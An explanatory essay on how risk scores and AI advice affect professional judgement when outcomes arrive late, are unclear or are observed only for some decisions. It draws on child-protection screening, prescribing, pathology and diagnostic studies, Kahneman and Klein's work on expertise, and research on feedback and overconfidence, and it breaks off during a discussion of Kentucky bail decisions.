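# How model outputs shape professional judgement when results come late or unclear

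## Decisions whose results arrive late, unclearly or not at all

In decision support, a model informs a decision that a person makes. The model may be a statistical formula, an image classifier or a language model, and its users include doctors, judges, loan officers and social workers. Many of them rarely find out soon whether a given decision was right, and some never do. This makes it hard for them to know when to trust the model, and for anyone else to know whether it has improved their work.

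Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and cannot visit every family. In the Colorado county studied in *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports. Someone reads the allegation aloud, others look up the family's history, and then the supervisor usually opens a screen with a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The team talks until everyone agrees on whether to send an investigator. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which observed screeners in a Colorado county before the county introduced its model, found that teams spent five to ten minutes on a case and decided after one or two minutes of discussion.

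In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, teams send an investigator in about 30 per cent of cases. Some of the remaining families are offered voluntary services. The others hear nothing, and often never learn that anybody reported them. If an adult in one of those homes is hurting a child, the team may find out when somebody reports the family again, or not at all. Grimon and Mills's randomised trial found 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury among children whose teams could consult the score, but even the researchers could see this only by matching child-welfare files to hospital records from the whole state.

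The model output is what the person sees on the screen. It can be a score, as here, a classification, such as "fracture" or "no fracture" on an X-ray, a recommendation, or written advice from a language model. A single model can produce more than one of these. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania also scores reports from 1 to 20, but when the score is 18 or higher and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software selects investigation by default. When the score is 12 or lower and all the children are at least seven, the default is no investigation. Supervisors can reverse these defaults and regularly do, according to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Such a reversal is an override, a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. Overrides are harder to identify when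 the model gives only a score, because a team that declines to investigate a report scored 14 has not clearly departed from a recommendation.

### How feedback fails

Outcome feedback tells people, after a decision, what the right answer was. The simplest problem with it is delay. A college waits years to see how the students it admitted turn out, and Lu and Yin note the same problem in long-term investment (*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, 2021).

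A good decision can turn out badly by chance, and a poor one can turn out well, so one result is weak evidence about the judgement behind it. In the Colorado tool, the highest possible score, 20, corresponded to a 48 per cent likelihood that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Even if that estimate were perfect, about half of the children with that score would stay at home, and a worker who remembered one of them could easily conclude that the score had been wrong. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on how to assess decisions, raises the related objection that grading people by results ignores what they believed and wanted when they decided.

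A selectively observed outcome is a result that comes to light only for some decisions. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of a lender, who learns whether an applicant repays only by making the loan, and an employer, who learns how a candidate performs only by hiring them. Child-abuse hotlines have the same gap, and *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulates it by recording outcomes only for the reports that a screener passes on for investigation. Similar cases that did go forward may not fill the gap, because the decision maker may have acted on something the records omit, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains. If two defendants with identical files struck the judge very differently in court, the one who was released is a poor guide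 to how the other would have behaved.

Some recorded results are proxy outcomes, which stand in for the ones that matter. Workers care about harm to the child, but the Colorado model predicts placement in foster care because that is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own files. Allegheny County's first model also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that target because families attract new reports for reasons other than serious abuse. Its current model predicts removal from home by court order. Yet the county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years", which is not the outcome in the training data. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists similar substitutions elsewhere, including the cost of care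 for medical need and re-arrest for reoffending. Evaluators have to use proxies too. Grimon and Mills counted hospital visits. In a trial in another county, which also favoured giving workers the score, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo counted later reports of maltreatment (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*).

Sometimes experts disagree about the right answer. Whether an online comment is "toxic" is a matter of opinion, so a model can only learn from labels that record people's opinions. To grade judgements, researchers have to choose a reference standard, the answer they count as correct, such as a biopsy result or a panel's verdict. A biopsy can settle a dispute between two doctors, but a panel's vote may only show which view had more supporters, and a professional who is marked wrong for disagreeing with it may have had good reasons.

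Acting on a judgement can also change the result later used to check it, a change known as the decision's treatment effect. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a treatment programme that raises a patient's medical costs while improving their health. If the hospital measures need by cost, a doctor who enrolled the patient because their need seemed high will later see high costs and take them as confirmation. Such feedback may be worse than none, because it can entrench a mistake.

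### How judgement goes wrong with a model on the screen

Reliance is how far a person's final judgement follows the model's output. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong and the person's own judgement would have been right, and under-reliance means rejecting the model when it is right and the person's own judgement is wrong. Both definitions depend on what the person would have thought without the model, but someone who sees the output first may never form that judgement. In many experiments, including Lu and Yin's, participants therefore give an answer, see the model's, and then answer again.

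Automation bias is a tendency to accept automated output and to discount, or not look for, evidence against it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines two kinds of mistake this bias leads to. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong output without checking it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the model did not flag it.

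Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested how correct and false alerts affected 120 medical students prescribing drugs in simulated hospital software. Each scenario included one drug that was unsafe for the patient. Students missed it in 49 per cent of scenarios without alerts and 8 per cent with accurate alerts. In other scenarios, the researchers made the software leave the unsafe drug unflagged and raise a false alert about a safe one. Students then missed the unsafe drug in 78 per cent of scenarios and withheld the safe drug in 64 per cent, against 7 per cent without alerts. They made these errors even though the researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and had put a drug reference within easy reach. The exact rates may not apply to practising doctors on a ward.

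Other biases can occur without a model. Anchoring is the tendency for the first number or answer people see to influence their later judgement, and a colleague's guess can be an anchor just as a risk score can. In the Colorado meetings, the team heard the allegation before the score, so a vivid story could have been the anchor. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that fit what one already believes. Overconfidence is being surer of one's judgement than its accuracy warrants. When Lu and Yin asked 315 people to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again, some of the predictions people made most confidently were ones the majority got wrong. Someone who is confident but wrong will tend to welcome a model that makes the same mistake and dismiss one that would have corrected it.

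### A hundred cases

Whether a model helps depends on how these tendencies balance out. In an invented example, a professional and a model separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The professional gets 75 right and the model gets 80.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional right | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| Professional wrong | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

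On a yes-or-no question, the professional and the model agree when both are wrong as well as when both are right. They therefore agree on 75 of the 100 cases, 65 that both get right and 10 that both get wrong, and disagree on the other 25. (The professional's own score is also 75, by coincidence.) If the professional never changes an answer on which the two agree, the final score is 65 plus the number of disagreements the professional settles correctly.

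A professional who always chose correctly when their answer differed from the model's would score 65 + 25 = 90, because both get the other ten cases wrong. Tossing a coin over each of the 25 disagreements would settle 12.5 correctly on average, for a score of 77.5. Always siding with the model would settle 15 correctly, for a score of 80. To beat the model alone, the professional must therefore settle at least 16 of the 25 correctly, or 64 per cent, on questions where the model is right more often than the professional.

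Synergy means that the person and model together perform better than either would alone, which here requires a score above 80. Improvement on the unaided person, which many researchers call augmentation, requires only a score above 75, and the coin achieves that. So a professional who can't tell good advice from bad would still do better with the model than without it. A study that compared professionals with and without the model would correctly report a benefit, but adopting the model's answers every time would have produced a larger one.

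Another way to calculate the score is to start at 80, the score for always following the model, and count overrides. Each override that corrects a model error adds one point, and each that replaces a right answer with a wrong one subtracts one. If the professional makes seven right overrides and five wrong ones, the score is 82. The five wrong overrides are under-reliance. The professional also followed the model in three of the ten cases where only the professional's first answer was right, which is over-reliance. These eight errors account for the gap between 82 and 90. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, prove that if the model is more accurate than the professional and the answers they agree on are left unchanged, synergy occurs exactly when more overrides are right than wrong.

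The possible gain from combining a professional's judgement with a model's depends on how much their mistakes overlap, as well as on how accurate each is. Suppose the professional is right on 75 of 100 questions and the model on 80. If the professional is right only where the model is too, always choosing the right answer when either has it gives a score of 80, so synergy is impossible. If at least one of them is right on every question, the same method gives 100. A less accurate adviser who makes different mistakes can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one who makes the same mistakes.

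Real results can come close to the invented ones. Campagner and colleagues tabulated seven clinical data sets in this way, including one in which radiologists read knee scans with a simulated model. The radiologists alone were right 76 per cent of the time and the model alone 80 per cent, while the radiologists using the model were right 77 per cent of the time. When their first reading differed from the model's, their final reading was right in 248 of 507 cases, about the rate expected by chance. Three of the seven data sets showed synergy, and in all three the clinicians alone were slightly or clearly more accurate than the model.

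Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, describe an experiment with the same contrast. In identifying birds from pictures, people scored 81 per cent, the model 73 and the two together 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the model 73 and the two together 69, which was much better than people alone but worse than the model alone. The second pattern is more typical. Across the 106 experiments in their meta-analysis, people with a model scored on average 0.64 standard deviations above people alone and 0.23 below the better of the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found similar results in newer experiments with generative AI, where people with a model scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of the two. The 0.35 figure rests on only 171 of 1,955 measured effects, because few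 of the experiments also tested the AI alone.

These calculations require knowing the correct answers. A professional who gets no outcome feedback can count 75 agreements with the model and 25 disagreements, but cannot tell which disagreements went well or that ten of the agreements were mistakes.

Researchers hold four views of what happens when professionals decide with a model. The first is that professionals follow models too readily and give up answers they would have got right alone. The second is that they override models too readily, trusting their own judgement when the model is the better guide. The third, more hopeful view is that professionals have knowledge the model lacks, such as the details of the current allegation, and so can correct it where its data fall short. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues,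 2025) defends the fourth view, that missing feedback explains much of the poor record of people working with models. Its evidence is that only 10 of the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis ever showed participants the right answers.

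## Why long experience can leave biased judgement uncorrected

Blaming missing feedback for the poor record of people working with models assumes that people learn from results when they get them. Psychologists were studying whether experience improves judgement long before supervisors used models. They concluded that it depends on the work, and that in some jobs people can grow more confident over the years without growing more accurate. A supervisor who has reviewed child-abuse reports every weekday for fifteen years might reasonably expect to be good at it, and to know when to trust a model's score and when to set it aside, but the experience may only have made the supervisor more confident.

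### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to map their disagreements about professional intuition and found fewer than they expected. Klein had studied fireground commanders, who direct crews at burning buildings and have no time to compare options. They usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it unless they spotted a flaw, and this generally worked. Other researchers in the same tradition, called naturalistic decision making, interviewed nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not explain how at first, but the researchers questioned them patiently and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs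 of infection in adults.

Early in his career, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training as a psychologist in the Israeli army. After each assessment, he felt certain that he could predict how the candidate would do. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he continued to feel just as certain about individual candidates. He later named this feeling the illusion of validity. His work belongs to the heuristics and biases tradition, which studies mental shortcuts and the errors they produce.

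Kahneman and Klein could agree largely because they had been thinking about different jobs. Their traditions also judged expertise by different standards. Klein's colleagues usually identify experts by their reputation among peers and measure everyone else against the best of them, while Kahneman's compare experts with the best prediction a formula can make from the same information. An experienced clinician may outperform every novice on the ward and still predict less accurately than the formula, so both camps can be right about the same person. By their own account, the remaining differences between Kahneman and Klein were more emotional than intellectual. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts exposed, while Klein enjoyed stories of bureaucratic procedures going wrong.

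Both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's description of intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation calls up something in memory. For this recognition to be skilled, the environment must contain valid cues, meaning observable things that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have been able to learn those cues through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Valid cues need not make the outcome certain. Poker has them, because good players win more over time even though any hand can lose. The expert also need not be able to name the cues, as the nurses could not.

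Work can lack valid cues or give people too little chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein doubt that anyone has useful intuitions about a share's future price, because the price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. A skyscraper fire may give valid warnings of collapse, but a firefighter who has never seen that kind of structural damage has had no chance to learn them. Child protection seems closer to the firefighter's case. A family's records evidently contain some valid cues, since the Colorado model can use them to pick out children at high risk of foster placement. But a worker who rarely hears what became of a family has little chance to learn which details mattered.

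The same person can be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and people who select staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company and bad at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals. It misleads people because the feedback they get on short-term tasks, which they do well, supports their confidence in long-term judgements, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

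### Confidence as a guide

Kahneman and Klein argue that people do not always feel unsure when they lack skill, because a correct intuition and a baseless one feel the same. Confidence depends heavily on how consistent the available information is, and several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can be very consistent. In a 1965 experiment that the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes, Stuart Oskamp had people read a case study in stages and found that the gap between their estimated and actual accuracy widened as they read. A professional who asks for more of the file before deciding may likewise gain more confidence than accuracy.

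Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give a rough figure for predictions: when people are 90 per cent confident, they are typically right about 70 per cent of the time. Their calibration, or how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy, is poor. The size of the gap varies. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, review a long dispute over whether early experimenters exaggerated overconfidence by choosing too many trick questions. Overconfidence shrank considerably when questions were picked at random. People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on very easy ones, so the 90-to-70 figure needs checking before anyone applies it to a given profession.

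Some experts know their limits. Klein's examples are weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, who typically decline to give opinions outside their own area. He and Kahneman link this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. If they are right, professionals who work without these conditions have had the least practice at doubting their own judgement, even though they most need to.

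### How poor judgement earns a good record

Experience can also make someone surer of a judgement that has little or no value. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) explain how in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, where they summarise a formal model they published in 1978. The model covers tasks in which a person judges a case, acts if the judgement is favourable, and later treats the result as a test of the judgement.

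When professionals see outcomes only for the cases they accept, their rejections go untested. Their success rate among accepted cases depends partly on the base rate, the share of all cases that would turn out well no matter who chose them. It also depends on the selection ratio, the share of cases they accept, and on any treatment effect, since accepted cases often get help that makes them succeed. Einhorn and Hogarth found that, under a wide range of conditions, these factors together produce enough good results to build and maintain confidence in poor judgement.

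People could correct for some of this by looking for evidence that they are wrong, but they tend not to. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that people more naturally remember how often something happened than work out a probability, which also requires keeping track of the times it did not happen. A manager remembers the good hires, but to judge how well they choose people, they would need to compare the proportion of their hires who did well with the proportion among the people they turned away. Einhorn and Hogarth see the same reluctance in how few people test their political beliefs by reading newspapers that oppose them.

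Einhorn and Hogarth's example of a treatment effect is a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously, and gives them better service. If good service brings bigger tips, the tips confirm his predictions whether or not he had any insight. He could find out by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well. But if his judgement is good, the experiment will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that a waiter who understood all this would necessarily run the test.

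Kahneman and Klein retell a more disturbing case from Robin Hogarth's 2001 book on intuition, which took it from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. A doctor in the early twentieth century believed he could sense which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. Many of his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. The waiter's belief was harmless and his evidence doubtful, but the doctor had prompt, repeated and apparently clear feedback, and each additional year of it would have made him more certain and more dangerous.

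### A recruiter with no skill

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply to a company, and a recruiter with no skill hires 200 of them. Sixty per cent of all applicants would succeed in the job without support, but the company supports its new staff, which raises the success rate among hires to 75 per cent. Because the recruiter chooses no better than chance, the hired and rejected applicants are equally promising on average. The table assumes that support would have helped the rejected applicants just as much.

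| | Hired | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would succeed without support | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Would succeed only with support | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Would fail even with support | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The recruiter sees 150 successes and 50 failures. Of the successes, 120 would have happened anyway and the other 30 came from support, so the recruiter's judgement contributed nothing. The recruiter never sees the 480 rejected applicants who would have succeeded without support. Learning that 60 per cent of such applicants usually succeed might even make matters worse, because the recruiter could take their own 75 per cent success rate as proof of good judgement. A recruiter with that record has little reason to consult a formula that might do better.

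The selection ratio here is 20 per cent, so the results of four in five decisions are missing. A low ratio also makes slight skill look greater than it is. Suppose, leaving support aside, that a different recruiter can divide the applicants into a better half and a worse half, with success rates of 70 and 50 per cent. Hiring 200 people from the better half gives a success rate of 70 per cent. If the company needed 800 people, the recruiter would have to hire all 500 from the better half and 300 from the worse half, and the rate would fall to 62.5 per cent even though the recruiter was equally skilled.

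If the company replaced the unskilled recruiter with a model that assigned scores at random, and hired the 200 applicants with the highest scores, about 150 of them would succeed. Although the model would be useless, its supplier could truthfully advertise that three-quarters of the candidates it recommended did well, compared with 60 per cent of applicants in general.

Overrides can look good for the same reason. Suppose the recruiter has this useless model and hires 40 people whom it recommended rejecting. About 30 of them will succeed, so the recruiter can name 30 good employees whom the company would have lost by following its recommendations. If the recruiter also rejects 40 people whom the model recommended hiring, about 30 of those would have succeeded with support, but nobody will find out, because only overrides that lead to a hire produce results.

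An override can seem justified even when the model is good. For example, a recruiter might hire 40 people the model recommended against, who each have a 65 per cent chance of success with support, instead of the 40 it recommended, who each have an 85 per cent chance. The recruiter gets 26 successful employees, but following the model would have produced 34. The recruiter sees that most of the 40 hires succeeded and cannot see that the other group would have produced eight more successes. A colleague who always followed the model would also see mostly successes, and could feel just as sure that following it was right.

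The company could test the recruiter's skill by hiring 100 of the rejected applicants at random and giving them the usual support. If the recruiter has no skill, about 75 of them will succeed, the same rate as among the chosen. Suppose instead that the support does nothing and the recruiter picked 200 people with a 75 per cent chance of success. Then 450 of the 600 applicants who would succeed are among the 800 rejected, and only about 56 of the 100 will do well. The existing record fits both explanations, so the company cannot tell them apart without hiring people its recruiter advised against. A child protection agency could likewise investigate a random sample of the reports it would normally close, though this would place some burden on workers and families. It could hardly run the opposite test, which would mean leaving alone children its staff believed to be in danger.

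### Kind and wicked environments

In *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (2015), Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer describe the general pattern in these cases. People acquire information in one setting and apply it in another. Standard statistics assumes that the two match, because it treats what a person has seen as a random sample of what they will have to judge. The match is close in a kind learning environment but not in a wicked one, where sound reasoning from what one has seen leads to the wrong answer. The typhoid doctor learned from patients he had touched. The recruiter learns from people whom the company hired and supported, and applies the lesson to new applicants, most of whom will be rejected.

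This description is useful because it places the fault in how the work is arranged, which an employer may be able to change. Hogarth and colleagues report that people judge probabilities better when their learning environment is structured to be kind. However, they treat a close match between the cases people learn from and the cases they later judge as necessary for accurate inference, not as a guarantee of it. If the cues have no predictive value, people can learn only that from even a perfectly representative sample of cases.

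Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) quotes Hogarth's example of someone in a kind environment, a meteorologist who knows a great deal about how weather systems develop and has plenty of current data. A forecast of rain for tomorrow can also be checked tomorrow, and issuing it does not change the weather. Even so, research that Kahneman and Klein cite found that meteorologists are better at forecasting temperature and rain than hail.

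Long-range political forecasting is at the other extreme. Philip Tetlock followed experts' predictions of political events for many years and found that these highly educated people did no better over the long term than untrained newspaper readers. Political forecasters wait years for results, but Kahneman and Klein attribute their failure to the task itself, which they think is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to foresee. They ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The century would have been very different in ways that nobody can specify.

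The contrast between weather and politics is therefore only weak evidence for the power of feedback, because weather forecasters have more valid cues as well as quicker results. Quicker results would help professionals whose cases contain something to learn. They would not have made Tetlock's experts more accurate, although they might have persuaded the experts to stop forecasting.

### What feedback does to overconfidence

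Experiments can separate the two conditions by giving people the answers in tasks with and without valid cues. In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) asked paid volunteers to judge, for example, whether an American or a European had written a sentence, or whether a stock had gone up or down. Everyone first studied a few examples, but only some people saw the correct answers. All the volunteers then chose between two answers for each new case and estimated the probability that they were right. Fischhoff and Slovic expected that seeing the correct answers would make people more confident but not more accurate.

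| Task | Saw answers: correct | Saw answers: confidence | No answers: correct | No answers: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 77.0% | 74.5% | 53.3% | 64.5% |
| Ulcers | 76.3% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| Stocks | 49.3% | 64.3% | 44.0% | 67.1% |
| Horse racing | 41.5% | 60.3% | 39.1% | 65.1% |
| Children's drawings | 54.1% | 66.7% | 52.3% | 67.7% |

The handwriting and ulcer tasks turned out to be learnable. After studying eight or ten solved examples, people became much more accurate at both, and slightly underconfident. The ulcer cases were artificial, and Fischhoff and Slovic had based the "correct" diagnosis on signs known to be informative, so there were valid cues to learn. With stocks and horses, people who had seen the answers did no better than chance, but still put their chance of being right above 60 per cent. Fischhoff and Slovic conclude that even slight familiarity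 with a task gives people plenty of theories about how to do it, which they assume to be correct without testing them. In another experiment, the researchers warned people that the task was close to impossible, and this reduced overconfidence only modestly.

These volunteers saw the answers together with the examples, which is not how professionals learn. In the experiments closest to professional work, a person sees several cues, such as a student's past grades and absences, predicts an outcome, and then finds out what it was. In their review of this research, Niu and Harvey conclude that outcome feedback usually fails to make people more accurate when there are more than two or three cues, or when the relationship between cue and outcome is not a straight line. In complex tasks it can make them worse. One explanation is that people are bad at learning relationships that hold only some of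 the time. Niu and Harvey think the evidence favours a second explanation, that people cannot tell from an outcome what to change. A forecaster who learns that a predicted grade was too high still does not know whether they put too much weight on past exams or too little on absences.

Feedback has done somewhat better at reducing overconfidence, at least when the questions concern a single subject. In one experiment that Niu and Harvey describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common. Those told after each answer whether they were right lost their initial overconfidence, and the others did not. Feedback mostly had no effect when people answered unrelated general-knowledge questions. Another researcher found no benefit on hard comparisons, where overconfidence usually occurs, even though the questions were all about countries and cities.

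Niu and Harvey's own experiments tested forecasts from a series of past figures, so they apply only loosely to someone weighing the details of a case. In the first experiment, 87 people saw ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries, forecast the following year's figure, and estimated the chance that each forecast was within 20 per cent of the true figure. One group learned the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts, while the other never did. Without feedback, overconfidence rose from 29 percentage points in the first ten forecasts to 38 in the last ten, apparently because people assumed they were improving with practice. With feedback, it stayed at 24 points, even after the feedback stopped.

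Feedback reduced overconfidence, but people remained badly overconfident and their forecasts were no more accurate overall. They overpredicted inflation less, but their forecasts also became more erratic, and the two effects cancelled out. A second experiment, with 388 people, found a smaller reduction in overconfidence and no clear repeat of the rise in overconfidence among people without feedback. Receiving feedback ten times helped no more than receiving it twice, which suggests that people quickly learned they were often wrong but did not learn to tell their good forecasts from their bad ones.

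Training people directly in calibration has a similar limit. Einhorn and Hogarth, citing work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, note that it is of limited use on tasks other than the one people practised. A doctor who learns how confident to be when diagnosing pneumonia may be as overconfident as before when diagnosing sepsis.

Niu and Harvey's review contains one encouraging result for decision support. In experiments where the cues are advisers' estimates of the answer, people learn from outcomes faster than they do with ordinary cues, because the outcome shows directly which adviser was closer and so whom to trust more next time. A model's prediction is also an estimate of the answer, so a screener who regularly found out what had happened to the children in the reports might learn how much weight to give the score well before learning which details in a family's file matter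 most.

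## The view that professionals follow models too readily

According to the first of the four views, professionals who cannot learn from results how much weight to give a model tend to give it too much. People who hold this view point out that hospitals, courts and agencies accept imperfect models partly because they expect a professional to catch the mistakes. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that this arrangement relies on people to review effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. If the reviewer usually agrees with the model's output, the organisation has much less protection than it thinks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses the problem among the risks to human autonomy.

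People who follow the same model may also make the same mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people labelling data made more systematic errors when they corrected a machine's suggestions than when they worked from scratch. Agreement between two labellers also became a poorer sign of quality, because both had seen the same suggestion. In work where results never arrive, agreement among colleagues may be the only check available.

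### Anchoring on the model's answer

Before some genetic tests, pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. If they overestimate, the test may miss a mutation. They usually estimate by eye and often disagree with one another.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, about half of them with more than 15 years' experience, to make this estimate for 20 images. At least two weeks later, they estimated again from the same images, but could now see a working model's estimate. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

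Researchers often describe the pull of advice with a simple formula:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

Here w is the weight given to the advice. Someone who first says 20 per cent, sees advice of 40 per cent and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a version of this formula to all 560 assisted estimates and found a weight of 0.55 on the expert's own earlier figure and 0.44 on the model's. With the ten-second limit, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

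Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually improves on both, so a weight near one half is not in itself a mistake. The stronger evidence of anchoring is that the experts still moved their estimates towards the model's figure when it was inaccurate, although by less.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the same side of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing, as the true figure. In 38 of the 560 assessments, an expert who had been right alone followed the model's estimate to the wrong side, compared with 29 in which an expert who had been wrong alone followed it to the right side. By this measure, following the model did slightly more harm than good. But with the model, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

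The 38 harmful changes amount to about 7 per cent of the 560 assessments, and earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. Counting this way understates the problem, because over-reliance is possible only when the expert starts out right and the model is wrong, and many of the assessments were not like that. However, some of the 38 changes might have happened without the model, since experts' estimates can vary from day to day and no comparison group repeated the task without it.

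Time pressure made harmful changes worse but not more common. The wrong estimates missed the true figure by an average of 28 percentage points with the time limit and 19 without it. The experts were also more confident with the model, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 5 compared with 3.30 without it.

### Saving effort and ending the search

Accepting a model's answer takes less work than checking it. Beck and colleagues tested this effect on 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half the workers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the correct one.

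Having to type corrections made workers more likely to agree with the AI but no less accurate. They challenged fewer figures and let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the other group, and this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

According to research cited in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025), police officers in New York responded to extra work in a similar way. When the police department required more paperwork for each street stop, officers made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches turned up contraband. Extra work can therefore discourage less justified actions the most. If an agency required a written reason for every override, the rule might prevent some good overrides and some bad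 ones, and its effect on accuracy would depend on how many of each it prevented.

The online workers caught 82 per cent of errors that involved a miscopied number, but only 31 per cent of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules. Many of them probably didn't understand the rules well enough to find the right figure themselves, so deference and laziness don't explain every error they missed. Because nobody did the task without suggestions, the experiment cannot distinguish workers who abandoned a right answer from those who never had one.

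People may also stop searching once the model has pointed something out. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that people who tire while searching images or text sometimes examine only what the AI has highlighted. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment may have done something similar when they missed unsafe drugs that the software had failed to flag.

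A language model can give an explanation as well as an answer, which may make further searching seem unnecessary. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raised the concern that fluent, assured wording conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, but found no study that tested this directly.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice when such advice is wrong. Their randomised trial involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three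 cases. The physicians did not have to read the advice, but about 70 per cent in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given the original advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with the original advice and 76.1 per cent with the altered advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, they reduced the adjusted reasoning score on those cases by about 28 points.

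The trial is good evidence that trained doctors let serious errors through when other sources were available to them, but weaker evidence that they abandoned their own correct judgements, because both groups had advice. Good advice in one group could have corrected a physician who would have missed a diagnosis alone. The same physician would have scored badly in the other group without abandoning a correct judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without advice. Correct advice made them much more accurate, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they had been alone. According to the review, people defer more to an AI when its answer is harder to verify.

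### Protection from blame

A professional can also have a selfish but sensible reason to follow a model, which is to take less of the blame if something goes wrong. This matters most when only some outcomes can be observed, depending on the decision made. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that only a judge's lenient mistakes are visible, so the judge risks blame for releasing a defendant but not for jailing one who would have behaved well.

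Kentucky was an unusually good place to study this. Before a bail decision, court staff scored the defendant on a checklist that gave points for things like a pending case or a past failure to appear in court. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An official then described the case to a judge over the phone, and could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

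In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the checklist unchanged. Judges could reject a recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Before the law, about 90 per cent of defendants had low or moderate scores, but judges released only 32 per cent without money bail.

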